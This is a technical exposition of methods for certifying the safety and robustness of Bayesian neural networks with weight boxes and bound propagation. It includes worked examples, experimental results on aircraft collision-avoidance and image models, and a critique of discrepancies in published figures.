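and the upper ends give $\zeta_i^U$ in the same way. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying $\sigma$ to the two limits gives the interval for the next layer. (For a function that rises and falls, one can split the interval into pieces on which it only rises or only falls.) After the last layer, the method has an interval for every output, valid for every input in $T$ and every weight vector in the box. If all the outputs these intervals allow lie in $S$, the box is safe.

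### A network with two weights

Consider the network

$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(w_1 x),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. The input may be anything in $T = [0.9, 1.1]$, and an output is safe if it is at least 1. Under the posterior, $w_1$ has mean 1, $w_2$ has mean 2, both have standard deviation 0.1, and they are independent.

The box that extends three standard deviations either side of the means has $w_1$ in $[0.7, 1.3]$ and $w_2$ in $[1.7, 2.3]$. The product $w_1 x$ lies between $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$ and $1.3 \times 1.1 = 1.43$. Both ends are positive, so ReLU does not change them. Multiplying by $w_2$ gives outputs between $1.7 \times 0.63 = 1.071$ and $2.3 \times 1.43 = 3.289$. Every output is at least 1, so the box is safe. Its probability is $0.9973^2$, which proves that $P_{\text{safe}} \ge 0.9946$.

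A box that extends four standard deviations would contain 0.9999 of the posterior, but $w_1$ could then be as low as 0.6 and $w_2$ as low as 1.6, so the lowest output would be $1.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.864$ and the box would fail the check. Because the check accepts or rejects a box as a whole, this box adds nothing to the bound, although almost all the networks in it are safe. With equal margins on both weights, the widest box that passes extends 3.33 standard deviations and gives a bound of 0.9983.

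Adding a second box to the original one also raises the bound, from 0.9946 to 0.9960. In the second box, $w_1$ lies in $[1.3, 1.6]$ and $w_2$ again lies in $[1.7, 2.3]$. The lowest output for this box is 1.989, so it is safe, and it holds 0.0013 of the posterior probability. The two boxes share only an edge, which has probability zero, so their probabilities can be added.

This example is small enough to work out the true probability of safety. With positive weights, the output is lowest at $x = 0.9$, so a network is safe exactly when $w_1 w_2 \ge 1/0.9$, which has a probability of about 0.99999. The box of four standard deviations contains some of the rare unsafe networks, so even a better method of propagating intervals could not have certified it.

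### Where intervals lose information

IBP found the exact range of outputs in that example because each weight and the input appeared only once in the formula. In larger networks, the same signal usually feeds many neurons. IBP lets each use of that signal vary separately, so the resulting intervals include outputs that no network in the box can produce.

Suppose a hidden signal $z$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$ feeds two outputs, $y_1 = uz$ and $y_2 = vz$, with $u$ in $[1.9, 2.1]$ and $v$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$. For safety, $y_1$ must exceed $y_2$ by at least 0.6. IBP gives a lower bound of 1.71 on $y_1$ and an upper bound of 1.21 on $y_2$, which proves only that $y_1$ exceeds $y_2$ by at least 0.50. The bound on $y_1$ uses $z = 0.9$ and the bound on $y_2$ uses $z = 1.1$, but $z$ can't have both values at once.

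Wicker and colleagues avoid this loss in the last layer by combining that layer with the safety constraint before propagating the intervals. For a classifier, this means subtracting one class's weights from the other's before multiplying by the hidden signal. The lead is then $(u - v)z$, where $u - v$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $z$ is at least 0.9. The lead is therefore at least $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and the box passes. This method doesn't reduce the loss in the hidden layers, which have no constraint to combine with.

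### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation (LBP) reduces the loss throughout the network. For each neuron, it computes two linear functions of the inputs and weights that bound the neuron's value from below and above, rather than just two numbers. Because these functions still contain the input, LBP can account for two neurons depending on it in the same way.

Multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain signal is not a linear operation, so the method needs linear bounds on the product. These come from McCormick's inequalities, a standard tool in optimisation. Since a weight is never below its lower limit and a signal is never below its own,

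$$(W - W^L)(z - z^L) \ge 0.$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives a lower bound that is linear in $W$ and $z$:

$$Wz \ge W^L z + W z^L - W^L z^L.$$

Starting from $(W^U - W)(z - z^L) \ge 0$ gives the matching upper bound,

$$Wz \le W^U z + W z^L - W^U z^L.$$

In the example with two outputs, the inequalities become $uz \ge 1.9z + 0.9u - 1.71$ and $vz \le 1.1z + 0.9v - 0.99$. Subtracting them gives

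$$y_1 - y_2 \ge 0.8z + 0.9u - 0.9v - 0.72.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $z = 0.9$, $u = 1.9$ and $v = 1.1$, where it equals 0.72. LBP therefore proves the same lead as the calculation with $u - v$, without treating the last layer specially.

Activation functions also need linear bounds. Suppose the value $\zeta$ entering a ReLU lies between $-1$ and $3$. The line $0.75\zeta + 0.75$ touches the ReLU at both ends of this range and lies above it in between, while the line $\zeta$ never exceeds it. LBP substitutes the linear functions from the previous layer into such lines, swapping the upper and lower functions whenever it multiplies by a negative number. This gives each output a lower bound that is a constant plus a multiple of each input and each weight. Such a function is easy to minimise over a box, because each variable takes the lower end of its interval if its coefficient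 is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

LBP usually gives tighter bounds than IBP but takes longer to compute them. For a network with $K$ hidden layers whose largest weight matrix has $n \times m$ entries, the computation per box is proportional to $Knm$ with IBP and $K^2nm$ with LBP. If a run of IBP fails to certify a box, a user can switch to LBP or try a smaller box.

### The whole algorithm

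The user chooses a number of rounds $N$ and a margin $\gamma$. In each round the algorithm does the following.

1. It draws a weight vector $w'$ from the posterior.
2. It widens $w'$ into a box by letting each weight move up or down by a margin that is larger for weights with a larger posterior variance.
3. It propagates $T$ and the box through the network together, by IBP or LBP.
4. It checks whether the resulting outputs satisfy every constraint of $S$, and keeps the box if they do.

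After the last round it adds up the probabilities of the boxes it has kept, taking care not to count overlaps twice.

Suppose the first draw for the two-weight network is $w' = (1.04, 1.91)$ and the margin is 0.3. The box runs from 0.74 to 1.34 for $w_1$ and from 1.61 to 2.21 for $w_2$. The lowest output in this box is 1.072, so the algorithm keeps it. The box contains 0.977 of the posterior probability, slightly less than the box around the means. If the next draw is $(0.92, 1.95)$, the lowest output in its box is 0.921 and the algorithm discards it, even though the drawn network's output never falls below 1.61 on $T$.

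Drawing from the posterior tends to place boxes where the probability is concentrated. With a wider margin, each box holds more probability but is less likely to pass. On the regression problem with $y = x^3$, Wicker and colleagues found that, over the values they tried, the bound rose with the number of draws and with the margin. LBP always gave slightly higher bounds than IBP.

The 2020 algorithm sets the margin by multiplying $\gamma$ by each weight's variance, whereas the margin is described in the later experiments as a number of standard deviations. Both are valid, but they give very different boxes. For the weights in the example, with variance 0.01 and standard deviation 0.1, $\gamma = 3$ gives a margin of 0.03 under the 2020 algorithm and 0.3 under the later description. The smaller box, centred on the means, would contain under 6% of the posterior probability.

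Sampling more weight boxes doesn't necessarily bring the bound to the true value because, as Wicker and colleagues point out, the errors of bound propagation remain. Using smaller boxes removes only some of these errors. Even when a box shrinks to a single network, IBP still has to propagate the whole of $T$ through it and may fail to certify a safe network. Closing that gap would also require dividing $T$ or using a more exact verifier.

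### Proving that boxes are unsafe

When the lower bound is low, an upper bound helps to tell an unsafe posterior from a weak proof. In 2023 Wicker and colleagues obtained an upper bound by looking for boxes in which every network is unsafe. If $\hat K_1, \hat K_2, \dots$ are such boxes and they don't overlap, then

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) \le 1 - \sum_i P(\hat K_i).$$

A network is unsafe if it fails at any one input in $T$, so a whole box of weights is unsafe if all its networks fail at the same input. To look for such an input, the algorithm draws a weight vector and runs an ordinary gradient attack on that one network, which returns a candidate $x_{\text{adv}}$. It then widens the weight vector into a box and propagates the box through the network with the input fixed at $x_{\text{adv}}$. If the resulting outputs all lie outside $S$, every network in the box is unsafe. When $S$ is defined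 by several constraints, it is enough that all the outputs violate the same one.

The result is sound even if the attack is poor, because the algorithm discards the box when the attack yields an input at which the box doesn't fail. When an attack on one network finds an input at which the whole box fails, the algorithm has proved that all of the infinitely many networks in the box fail there.

Suppose the two-weight network now has to produce an output of at least 2. At $x = 0.9$, the network at the average weights gives 1.8, so an attack will find this input. Consider the box with $w_1$ in $[0.7, 1.0]$ and $w_2$ in $[1.7, 2.2]$. Its highest output at $x = 0.9$ is 1.98, so every network in the box is unsafe. The box holds 0.487 of the posterior, which proves that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.514. Propagating the whole of $T$ would not have proved these networks unsafe, because outputs in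 the box reach 2.42 at $x = 1.1$.

For the lower bound, one can take the box with $w_1$ in $[1.15, 1.4]$ and $w_2$ in $[1.95, 2.4]$. The lowest output over this box is 2.018, and the box holds 0.046 of the posterior. Together, the two boxes bound $P_{\text{safe}}$ between 0.046 and 0.514, and the true value is about 0.16. Weights outside both boxes are not classified as safe or unsafe, and more boxes would narrow the range from both sides.

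The same intervals of weights can also bound the averaged prediction, but then every box counts, whether it is safe or not.

### Posteriors made of stored samples

HMC approximates the posterior with a list of stored weight vectors and places no probability between them, so Wicker and colleagues set the margin to zero. Each box is then a single weight vector, and its probability is the fraction of the list that vector makes up. Propagation reduces to verifying an ordinary network with fixed weights.

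Suppose a model consists of 100 stored networks of equal weight, and the algorithm proves 93 safe and 4 unsafe but can't decide the remaining 3. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ for that model lies between 0.93 and 0.96. The certificate doesn't cover any other network, even one that differs only slightly from a stored one.

With VI, a single wide box can contain most of the Gaussian posterior's probability, but each stored network in this list adds only its own share, so proving a bound of 0.93 takes at least 93 successful checks.

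In 2020 Wicker and colleagues suggested another way to handle posteriors to which the product formula does not apply, which is to keep boxes of positive width and estimate their probability by Monte Carlo sampling. The proof that the networks in each box are safe remains sound, but the estimated probability has a sampling error, so the final bound is again statistical.

### The 2020 experiments

The main test in 2020 was VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It takes four numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and chooses one of nine pieces of advice for the pilot, such as to climb or descend. Wicker and colleagues used VI to train a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units on about five million examples, and the network reached 91% accuracy on test data.

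They checked four properties. Two of them, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, require a certain piece of advice to be preferred throughout a region, while $\phi_3$ and $\phi_4$ require that it never be preferred. Here, "descend" and "climb" mean doing so at 1,500 feet per minute or faster.

| Property | IBP bound | IBP time | LBP bound | LBP time | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi_1$: always "descend" | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s | 10,500 |
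| $\phi_2$: always "climb" | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s | 9,000 |
| $\phi_3$: never "descend" | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s | 2,000 |
| $\phi_4$: never "climb" | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s | 2,000 |

LBP took a little over five times as long as IBP. It cut the share of the posterior left unproven from 3.0% to 1.3% for $\phi_2$ and from 2.6% to 2.0% for $\phi_1$, but made no visible difference for the other two properties. The formulas for computing time give no gap between the two methods in a network with a single hidden layer, since $K$ and $K^2$ are then equal. The factor of five is therefore a fixed overhead of handling linear functions, and the gap should be larger in deeper networks.

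The input region for $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ consists of three separate boxes. Wicker and colleagues bounded the probability of safety on each box and combined the results with the union bound, which adds up the maximum failure probabilities for the three boxes. Three bounds of 0.99 would give 0.97 for the whole region. This can understate the true probability of safety, because a network that fails on one box may well fail on another, and the union bound counts it each time.

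All the regions for $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ lie where the relevant advice is correct according to the data. The high bounds show that nearly all the networks match the data there, but they don't show how the system behaves near the boundaries between different pieces of advice.

The tests on MNIST digits used much larger networks. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, Wicker and colleagues used IBP to prove that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeded 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. They also compared their bounds with estimates from 500 networks drawn from the posterior. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units (about 670,000 weights), the average bound was within 5% of the estimate.

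The perturbations in these experiments were small. Networks with one hidden layer were tested with changes of up to 0.025 per pixel, but those with two hidden layers with changes of only up to 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one grey level of a stored image is about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is too small to turn one stored image into another. The experiment showed that the calculation could handle hundreds of thousands of weights, but the certificates offered hardly any protection against an attacker. By 2024 Wicker and colleagues were reporting non-trivial certificates for networks with four hidden layers and for images with more than 16,000 input values, using training methods that make networks easier to certify.

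### Certifying a whole input space

The 2023 study covered an entire system, HCAS, rather than a few chosen regions. HCAS, the horizontal counterpart of VCAS, advises a pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. Wicker and colleagues divided the data into 40 parts and trained a Bayesian neural network with 125 hidden units on each. They split the space of possible encounters into about 1.8 million boxes and computed a lower and an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ for each box. A network counts as safe on a box if, at every point in the box, it gives the advice prescribed for that box in the data.

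They called a box safe if the lower bound exceeded 0.98 and unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05. With these thresholds, 74.0% of the boxes came out as certified safe, 20.6% as certified unsafe and 5.9% as undecided. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the published counts for one type of advice are inconsistent.)

Among the kinds of advice with consistent or nearly consistent counts, "clear of conflict" had the smallest share of undecided boxes, at 0.9%, with 77.9% safe and 21.1% unsafe. For strong right turns, only 55.0% were safe and 37.0% were unsafe. Wicker and colleagues suspect that strong turns did worse because the training data contain fewer examples of them. They suggest collecting more data for these cases or training the networks for robustness.

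The system's accuracy was 92%, and Wicker and colleagues conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. This figure is the difference between 92% and 74%, so it includes boxes that the method could not classify as safe or unsafe, some of which may be safe. An "unsafe" result also doesn't necessarily mean that the aircraft are in danger. Where the prescribed advice changes from one box to the next, a network that switches slightly too early or late fails on one of them. The table doesn't separate such cases from serious errors.

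Computing both bounds took an average of 0.544 seconds per box with VI. The total would have been more than 11 days on a single process, but running the checks in parallel reduced it to 61 hours. With HMC, the average was 0.073 seconds, partly because single weight vectors never overlap and so need no correction.

Wicker and colleagues used the same pair of bounds to measure how much noise a model tolerates. They enlarged the input box in steps of 0.01 for as long as they could prove $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 0.7. They also started from a large box and searched for the smallest size at which they could prove $P_{\text{safe}}$ was below 0.7. For a model that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, the two sizes were typically about 0.03 and 0.06. For a model of a power plant's output, they were roughly 0.18 and just under 0.32. $P_{\text{safe}}$ crosses 0.7 somewhere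 between the two sizes. On MNIST, the gap between them grew as the networks became wider or deeper, mainly because proving a network unsafe required much larger perturbations.

They also ran gradient attacks on an MNIST model to find the perturbation size at which a sampled estimate of $P_{\text{safe}}$ fell below one half. For every attack, this size lay between the certified safe and unsafe sizes. Sound bounds should give this result, but agreement with attacks on one example is a weak test of the method as a whole.

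The settings reported for the collision-avoidance study do not explain its results. Wicker and colleagues state that they used five boxes per region, each with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. Such a box holds at most 98.8% of the distribution of any one weight. The connections between the four inputs and the 125 hidden units alone have 500 weights, so by the product formula a box holds at most 0.2% of the posterior. Five boxes hold less than 1%, far too little to prove either a lower bound above 0.98 or an upper bound below 0.05. The margin of two standard deviations reported for the concrete and power-plant models raises the same problem. Either the boxes were much wider than stated, or Wicker and colleagues computed their probability differently from the formula. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 74.0% is better read as an example of the kind of result such an analysis could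 produce than as an established fact about these 40 networks.

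## Finding larger sets of safe weights

The margins that Wicker and colleagues stated for their 2023 study can't produce the results they reported, because a box of fixed width holds less of the posterior with every weight in the network. If the posterior is a Gaussian with $n$ independent weights, a box that extends $k$ standard deviations either side of the means holds a probability of

$$\big(2\Phi(k) - 1\big)^n.$$

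For $k = 2.5$ each factor is 0.9876, so with 1,000 weights the product is about 4 in a million. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) makes the same point with a box of three standard deviations, which holds less than 0.08 of the posterior. With 1,000 weights, $k$ has to be about 4.05 for the box to hold 0.95.

| Number of weights | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 6$ |
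|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 0.939 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 100,000 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| 1,000,000 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.564 | 0.998 |

The necessary width grows slowly with the number of weights, and five or six standard deviations are enough even for a million. But these figures assume a box centred on the means, which is the best case. The algorithm of Wicker and colleagues centres its boxes on random draws, and these boxes hold a probability of $(2\Phi(k/\sqrt2) - 1)^n$ on average. With 1,000 weights, such a box needs about 5.7 standard deviations to hold an average of 0.95.

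### Why wide boxes fail the check

A larger margin widens the box but can make it fail the safety check, because wide boxes contain some very unusual networks.

Suppose an output is the sum of 100 independent weights, each with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.01, and is safe if it is at least 1. The mean output is 2, and its standard deviation is only 0.1 because the weights' deviations mostly cancel. The safety threshold is therefore ten standard deviations below the mean, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is almost exactly 1. However, a box that extends $k$ standard deviations either side of each weight's mean includes the network in which all 100 weights take their lowest values, which has output $2 - k$. The box is therefore safe only if $k$ is at most 1, and at $k = 1$ it contains only $0.683^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-17}$, of the probability.

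The box contains the bad network, so even a verifier with exact bounds would reject it. When a neuron adds up $m$ signals of similar size, the range of its value over a box grows in proportion to $m$, but its typical variation across the posterior grows only with $\sqrt m$. Boxes therefore work best when the posterior is very narrow compared with the safety margin. In deeper networks, IBP and LBP also give loose bounds, which makes the problem worse.

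### Overlapping boxes and the published figures

Large boxes around nearby draws overlap, and adding up their probabilities would count the shared part more than once. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so its probability is easy to compute. Wicker and colleagues use this in 2023 to correct the total with a Bonferroni inequality,

$$P\Big(\bigcup_i \hat H_i\Big) \ge \sum_i P(\hat H_i) - \sum_{i<j} P(\hat H_i \cap \hat H_j).$$

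The series has the opposite signs in the preprint, apparently by mistake. The inequality is sound but weak when the overlaps are large. For example, three boxes that each have probability 0.9, with probability 0.85 in each pairwise overlap, give a lower bound of $2.7 - 2.55 = 0.15$, while one box alone would give 0.9.

The correction can't explain the collision-avoidance results. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases, so five boxes that extend 2.5 standard deviations in each direction hold less than one part in a million of the posterior, however their overlaps are counted. Even a box centred on the posterior mean would have to extend about 4.3 standard deviations in each direction to hold the reported 0.98.

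Scaling the margin by each weight's variance, as the printed algorithm does, instead of by its standard deviation doesn't help either. The prior variance was 0.5, and training data normally reduce the variance, so the boxes would be even narrower.

A third candidate is an error that Batten and colleagues found in the code released with the 2020 paper. The paper describes the correct calculation, which multiplies across the weights to get each box's probability and then adds the boxes' probabilities. The code reverses these steps. For each weight, it merges the intervals from all the safe boxes and computes the probability of the merged interval, then it multiplies these probabilities across the weights.

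For example, suppose a network has two weights. One safe box contains all the networks in which both weights are below their medians, and another contains all those in which both are above. Each box has probability 0.25, so the total is 0.5. The code would merge the lower and upper halves for each weight, get a probability of 1 for both weights, and return 1. It would count as safe all the networks with one high weight and one low weight, which nobody has checked. More draws make the error worse, since the merged intervals soon cover almost the whole range of every weight.

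Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning researchers to check this part of the code without telling them it might contain an error, and both found the same error. Batten and colleagues call the values published in 2020 large overestimates. The method is sound, but the bounds of 0.97 and above for the VCAS aircraft system shouldn't be relied on until someone recomputes them. The error also inflated the 2020 bounds for MNIST. With the corrected code, Batten and colleagues got an average bound of only 22% for the network with two hidden layers of 512 units.

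Batten and colleagues don't discuss the code for the 2023 study. If it contained the same error, five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations in 1,255 dimensions would give a bound of roughly 0.1, which is much too high but still far below 0.98. None of the three explanations accounts for the 2023 figures.

### Expanding a box until it fails

The 2020 algorithm uses the same margin for every draw and image. Batten and colleagues instead adjust it for each draw. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), takes a small step size $\lambda$ and repeats the following for each draw.

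1. It draws a weight vector $w$ from the posterior.
2. It builds the box $[w - \lambda\sigma,\, w + \lambda\sigma]$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, and checks it with LBP.
3. If the box passes, it tries $2\lambda\sigma$, then $3\lambda\sigma$, and so on.
4. At the first failure, it keeps the last box that passed and moves on to the next draw.

The bound is the probability of the union of all the boxes it has kept.

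In the two-weight network from the previous section, $w_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ with a required output of at least 1, the draw $(0.92, 1.95)$ contributed nothing at a fixed margin of 0.3. PIE with steps of 0.01 expands the box around the same draw until the margin reaches 0.26, where the lowest output is 1.004. That box contains 0.946 of the posterior. With steps of 0.1, PIE would stop at a margin of 0.2, and the box would contain only 0.818.

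### Letting the gradient choose the direction

PIE stops as soon as one side of the box reaches the unsafe region, even if there is room on the other sides. In the example, only low weights are unsafe, so the box could extend much further upwards. The second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), expands the box into this room.

The safety condition can be written as $a^\top f^w(x) \ge b$. For a classifier, $a^\top f^w(x)$ is the lead of the correct class over one rival. After each draw, GIE computes the gradient of this lead with respect to every weight, at the unperturbed input. If raising a weight increases the lead, the box grows by $\lambda\sigma(1+\rho)$ upwards and by $\lambda\sigma$ downwards at each step, where $\rho$ is a positive number chosen by the user. If raising the weight reduces the lead, the box grows by the larger amount downwards and the smaller amount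 upwards. If the gradient is zero, it grows by the larger amount in both directions. Zero gradients are common in ReLU networks because small changes to the weights feeding an inactive unit do not affect the output.

In the two-weight network, both gradients are positive. With $\rho = 1$, GIE extends the box 0.26 downwards and 0.52 upwards from the same draw. The lowest output is still 1.004, but the box now contains 0.9987 of the posterior probability.

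The gradient describes the network only near the drawn weights and at one input, so it can point the wrong way for a large box. This doesn't affect soundness, because LBP still checks every box over all of $T$. A poor direction only makes the expansion stop early.

Batten and colleagues prove that PIE's bound is never lower than the fixed-width method's if both use the same draws and the same initial margin. PIE's first check is then the same as the fixed-width method's, so for any box that passes, PIE keeps either that box or a larger one around it.

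They claim the same for GIE and say the proof is similar, but the argument doesn't apply because GIE's first box is already larger than the fixed one and can fail where the fixed one passes. They note that a large $\rho$ can push GIE's box into the unsafe region and give GIE a lower bound than PIE. Checking the fixed box first and keeping it as a fallback would restore the guarantee.

### Results on digits and photographs

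The proof compares the methods for the same draws, but PIE and GIE make several checks per draw. Batten and colleagues therefore gave each method the same number of LBP checks per image in the experiments. They tuned the fixed-width method's margin by grid search. The table gives the average lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ in per cent. The last row is for a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the other rows are for MNIST networks.

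| Hidden layers × units | Accuracy | Perturbation $\epsilon$ | Fixed width | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 96% | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 256 | 94% | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 1 × 512 | 94% | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 256 | 92% | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 82% | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 × 1024 | 68% | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 × 50 | 96% | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
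| 2 × 150 | 92% | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Convolutional | 72% | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

Expansion more than doubled the bound for all three networks with a single hidden layer. It helped much less with two hidden layers, and for the largest network, which has about 1.9 million weights, no method proved anything. Batten and colleagues describe the bounds in their abstract as "up to 40% tighter", which doesn't match their table. The largest gain in the table is 32.4 percentage points, and the largest ratio of new to old bound is nearly four.

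The CIFAR-10 result uses a perturbation size of zero, so it certifies only that a share of the posterior classifies the original photograph correctly and gives no guarantee against an attacker. The result is also limited because the five convolutional layers have fixed weights, and only the three layers after them are Bayesian.

The first six MNIST networks come from the 2020 study, and their posteriors are very narrow, with standard deviations of about 0.00001. Networks drawn from one such posterior are almost identical, so they tend to be all safe or all unsafe. For the 1 × 256 network, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. Batten and colleagues trained the 2 × 50 and 2 × 150 networks, which have standard deviations about a hundred times larger. These two networks are a better test of a method for Bayesian models, and on them GIE beat the fixed-width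 method by 13.2 and 6.6 points.

The gradient made the most difference on images of intermediate difficulty. On one CIFAR-10 image, $\rho = 0.2$ raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. The best value of $\rho$ varied between networks, but for each network, some positive value did better than $\rho = 0$.

On the MNIST networks, PIE needed eight expansions before the bound became meaningful and at most 13 to reach its maximum. The mass formula predicts such a sudden rise in the bound, since with 100,000 weights a centred box holds almost none of the posterior mass when it extends four standard deviations each way and most of it at five. Computing the gradients added between 0.2% and 3.3% to the running time, with the smallest increase for the largest network. Batten and colleagues report only these relative increases.

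They also drew 50 networks from each posterior and checked each one with IBP. For most models, the share that passed was still clearly higher than the bound from PIE or GIE.

### Why exact solvers do not carry over

Tighter checks would allow even larger boxes. For ordinary ReLU networks, exact checks often use mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on. If the weights are fixed, the rest of the network is linear, so a solver can find the true worst case.

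If the weights are also unknown, the problem contains products of variables. The two-weight network already contains $w_2 w_1 x$, which has degree three, and each further layer raises the degree by one. Batten and colleagues point out that these polynomial terms prevent the direct use of mixed-integer methods.

This difficulty can be avoided when checking a single box. A signal $z$ that has passed through a ReLU is never negative, so if a weight lies in $[w^L, w^U]$, its product with $z$ can take exactly the values from $w^L z$ to $w^U z$. Both limits are linear in $z$. In a fully connected network, each weight occurs in only one product, so replacing the products with these limits keeps the check exact. Solving the resulting program is still slow for large networks, and it only shows whether a given box is safe. It doesn't describe the full set $H$ of safe weights, which has a curved boundary,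 such as $w_1 w_2 = 1/0.9$ in the two-weight example.

### More boxes, or other shapes

Adding more boxes does not make up for boxes that are too small. Wicker and colleagues estimated that the number of draws must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons to keep the same accuracy. Batten and colleagues argue that the number must grow exponentially with the number of weights, and the mass formula supports this claim for boxes of fixed width. With 1,000 weights and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, covering 0.95 of the posterior takes at least 250,000 boxes, even if each box held as much of the posterior as the centred one and none overlapped. With 2,000 weights, it takes at least 68 billion.

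One could instead split each failed box into smaller ones and check those, a form of branch and bound. Wicker and colleagues mention this option but expect computing time to rise sharply. Halving the range of each of 1,000 weights once produces $2^{1000}$ pieces. More draws therefore can't be expected to bring the bound close to the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ in a network of useful size, even with an exact check for each box.

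Batten and colleagues conclude that certifying larger networks depends on verifying a single large box of weights. This makes the result very sensitive to loose bound propagation, which gets worse as networks grow. They recommend tighter verification to address both problems, but it can't remove the limit set by the shape of the box.

In the sum of 100 weights, the best possible box has no upper limits and cuts off each weight at one standard deviation below its mean. Its probability is $0.841^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, while the true probability of safety is practically 1. The safe set in this example is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Its exact probability is easy to calculate because a sum of independent Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, whereas no manageable number of boxes gives a close estimate. Networks with hidden layers have curved safe sets,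 and a useful shape for them must be easy both to verify and to integrate over.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, also use boxes around the mean weights, for networks that control a system over unlimited time. They call the box "a somewhat restrictive shape" and leave more general shapes to future work. Their method uses mixed-integer programming and, according to Batten and colleagues, works only for small networks. Once they have proved a box safe, they change the model to reject any weights outside it, so every network the model can then draw is safe. A low probability for the box therefore matters less than it does when the aim is to bound the probability of safety. However, the controller no longer follows the posterior that training produced, and a small box removes most of the disagreement between networks that was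 used to measure uncertainty.

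## Bounding the averaged prediction of a Bayesian neural network

A network that fails at one input in $T$ counts fully against $P_{\text{safe}}$, but it can do only limited damage to the averaged prediction, because the lowest probability it can give the true class is zero. A bound on the average can therefore make use of the whole posterior, including networks that fail the safety check. In classification, the quantity to bound is the average probability of class $c$,

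$$A_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\text{softmax}_c(f^w(x))\big],$$

and the bounds have to hold for every $x$ in $T$. In regression, the quantity is the average output, without the softmax.

### Weighing each box by its worst output

Wicker and colleagues bound $A_c$ with the same kind of weight boxes that they use for $P_{\text{safe}}$. For each box $J_i$, interval or linear bound propagation gives a lowest score $y_l^L$ and a highest score $y_l^U$ for every class $l$. The probability of class $c$ is lowest when its own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible:

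$$p_i^L = \frac{\exp(y_c^L)}{\exp(y_c^L) + \sum_{l \ne c}\exp(y_l^U)}.$$

Swapping the lower and upper limits gives the highest probability, $p_i^U$. For example, if the true class has a score of at least 2 and the only other class has a score of at most 0.6, $p_i^L$ is about 0.80.

The method weights each box's worst value by the posterior probability that the box holds. It knows nothing about the networks outside the boxes, so it assigns them the worst conceivable value, which is 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound. If the boxes do not overlap, then for every $x$ in $T$

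$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,p_i^L \;\le\; A_c(x) \;\le\; \sum_i P(J_i)\,p_i^U + \Big(1 - \sum_i P(J_i)\Big).$$

Suppose there are two classes and the true class has a probability of at least 0.8 everywhere in the boxes. If the boxes hold 0.9 of the posterior, the lower bound is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. This is more than one half, so the decision is correct throughout $T$. If the boxes hold only 0.5, the lower bound is 0.40, which does not certify the decision, because the networks in the other half of the posterior might assign probability 1 to the wrong class. A certificate requires the boxes to hold more than 0.625 of the posterior.

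Boxes that add nothing to $P_{\text{safe}}$ can still raise this bound. Suppose the boxes where the true class has probability at least 0.8 hold 0.6 of the posterior, which gives a bound of 0.48. Another box holds 0.2 of the posterior, but it fails the safety check because the true class's probability can fall to 0.4 in it. Including this box adds 0.08 and raises the bound to 0.56, which is above 0.5 and so enough to certify the prediction.

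Wicker and colleagues extend the formula to regression by leaving out the softmax. But a regression output has no lowest possible value, so if a Gaussian posterior leaves any probability outside the boxes, the lower bound on the average is minus infinity. Adams and colleagues described earlier certification methods as limited to posteriors with a finite range. Wicker and colleagues claim to cover unbounded posteriors, which is true for class probabilities but not for the average output in regression.

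The median does not have this problem. Wicker and colleagues give a bound on it for absolute-error loss, which works whenever less than half of the posterior lies outside the boxes. Suppose three boxes each hold 0.3 of the posterior, and their lowest outputs are 1, 2 and 3. At least 0.6 of the posterior then gives an output of 2 or more, so the median is at least 2, whatever the outputs from the remaining 0.1.

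They also cover decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to diagnose it whenever its probability exceeds 0.1. Certifying the diagnosis then requires proving only that the average probability stays above 0.1 throughout $T$.

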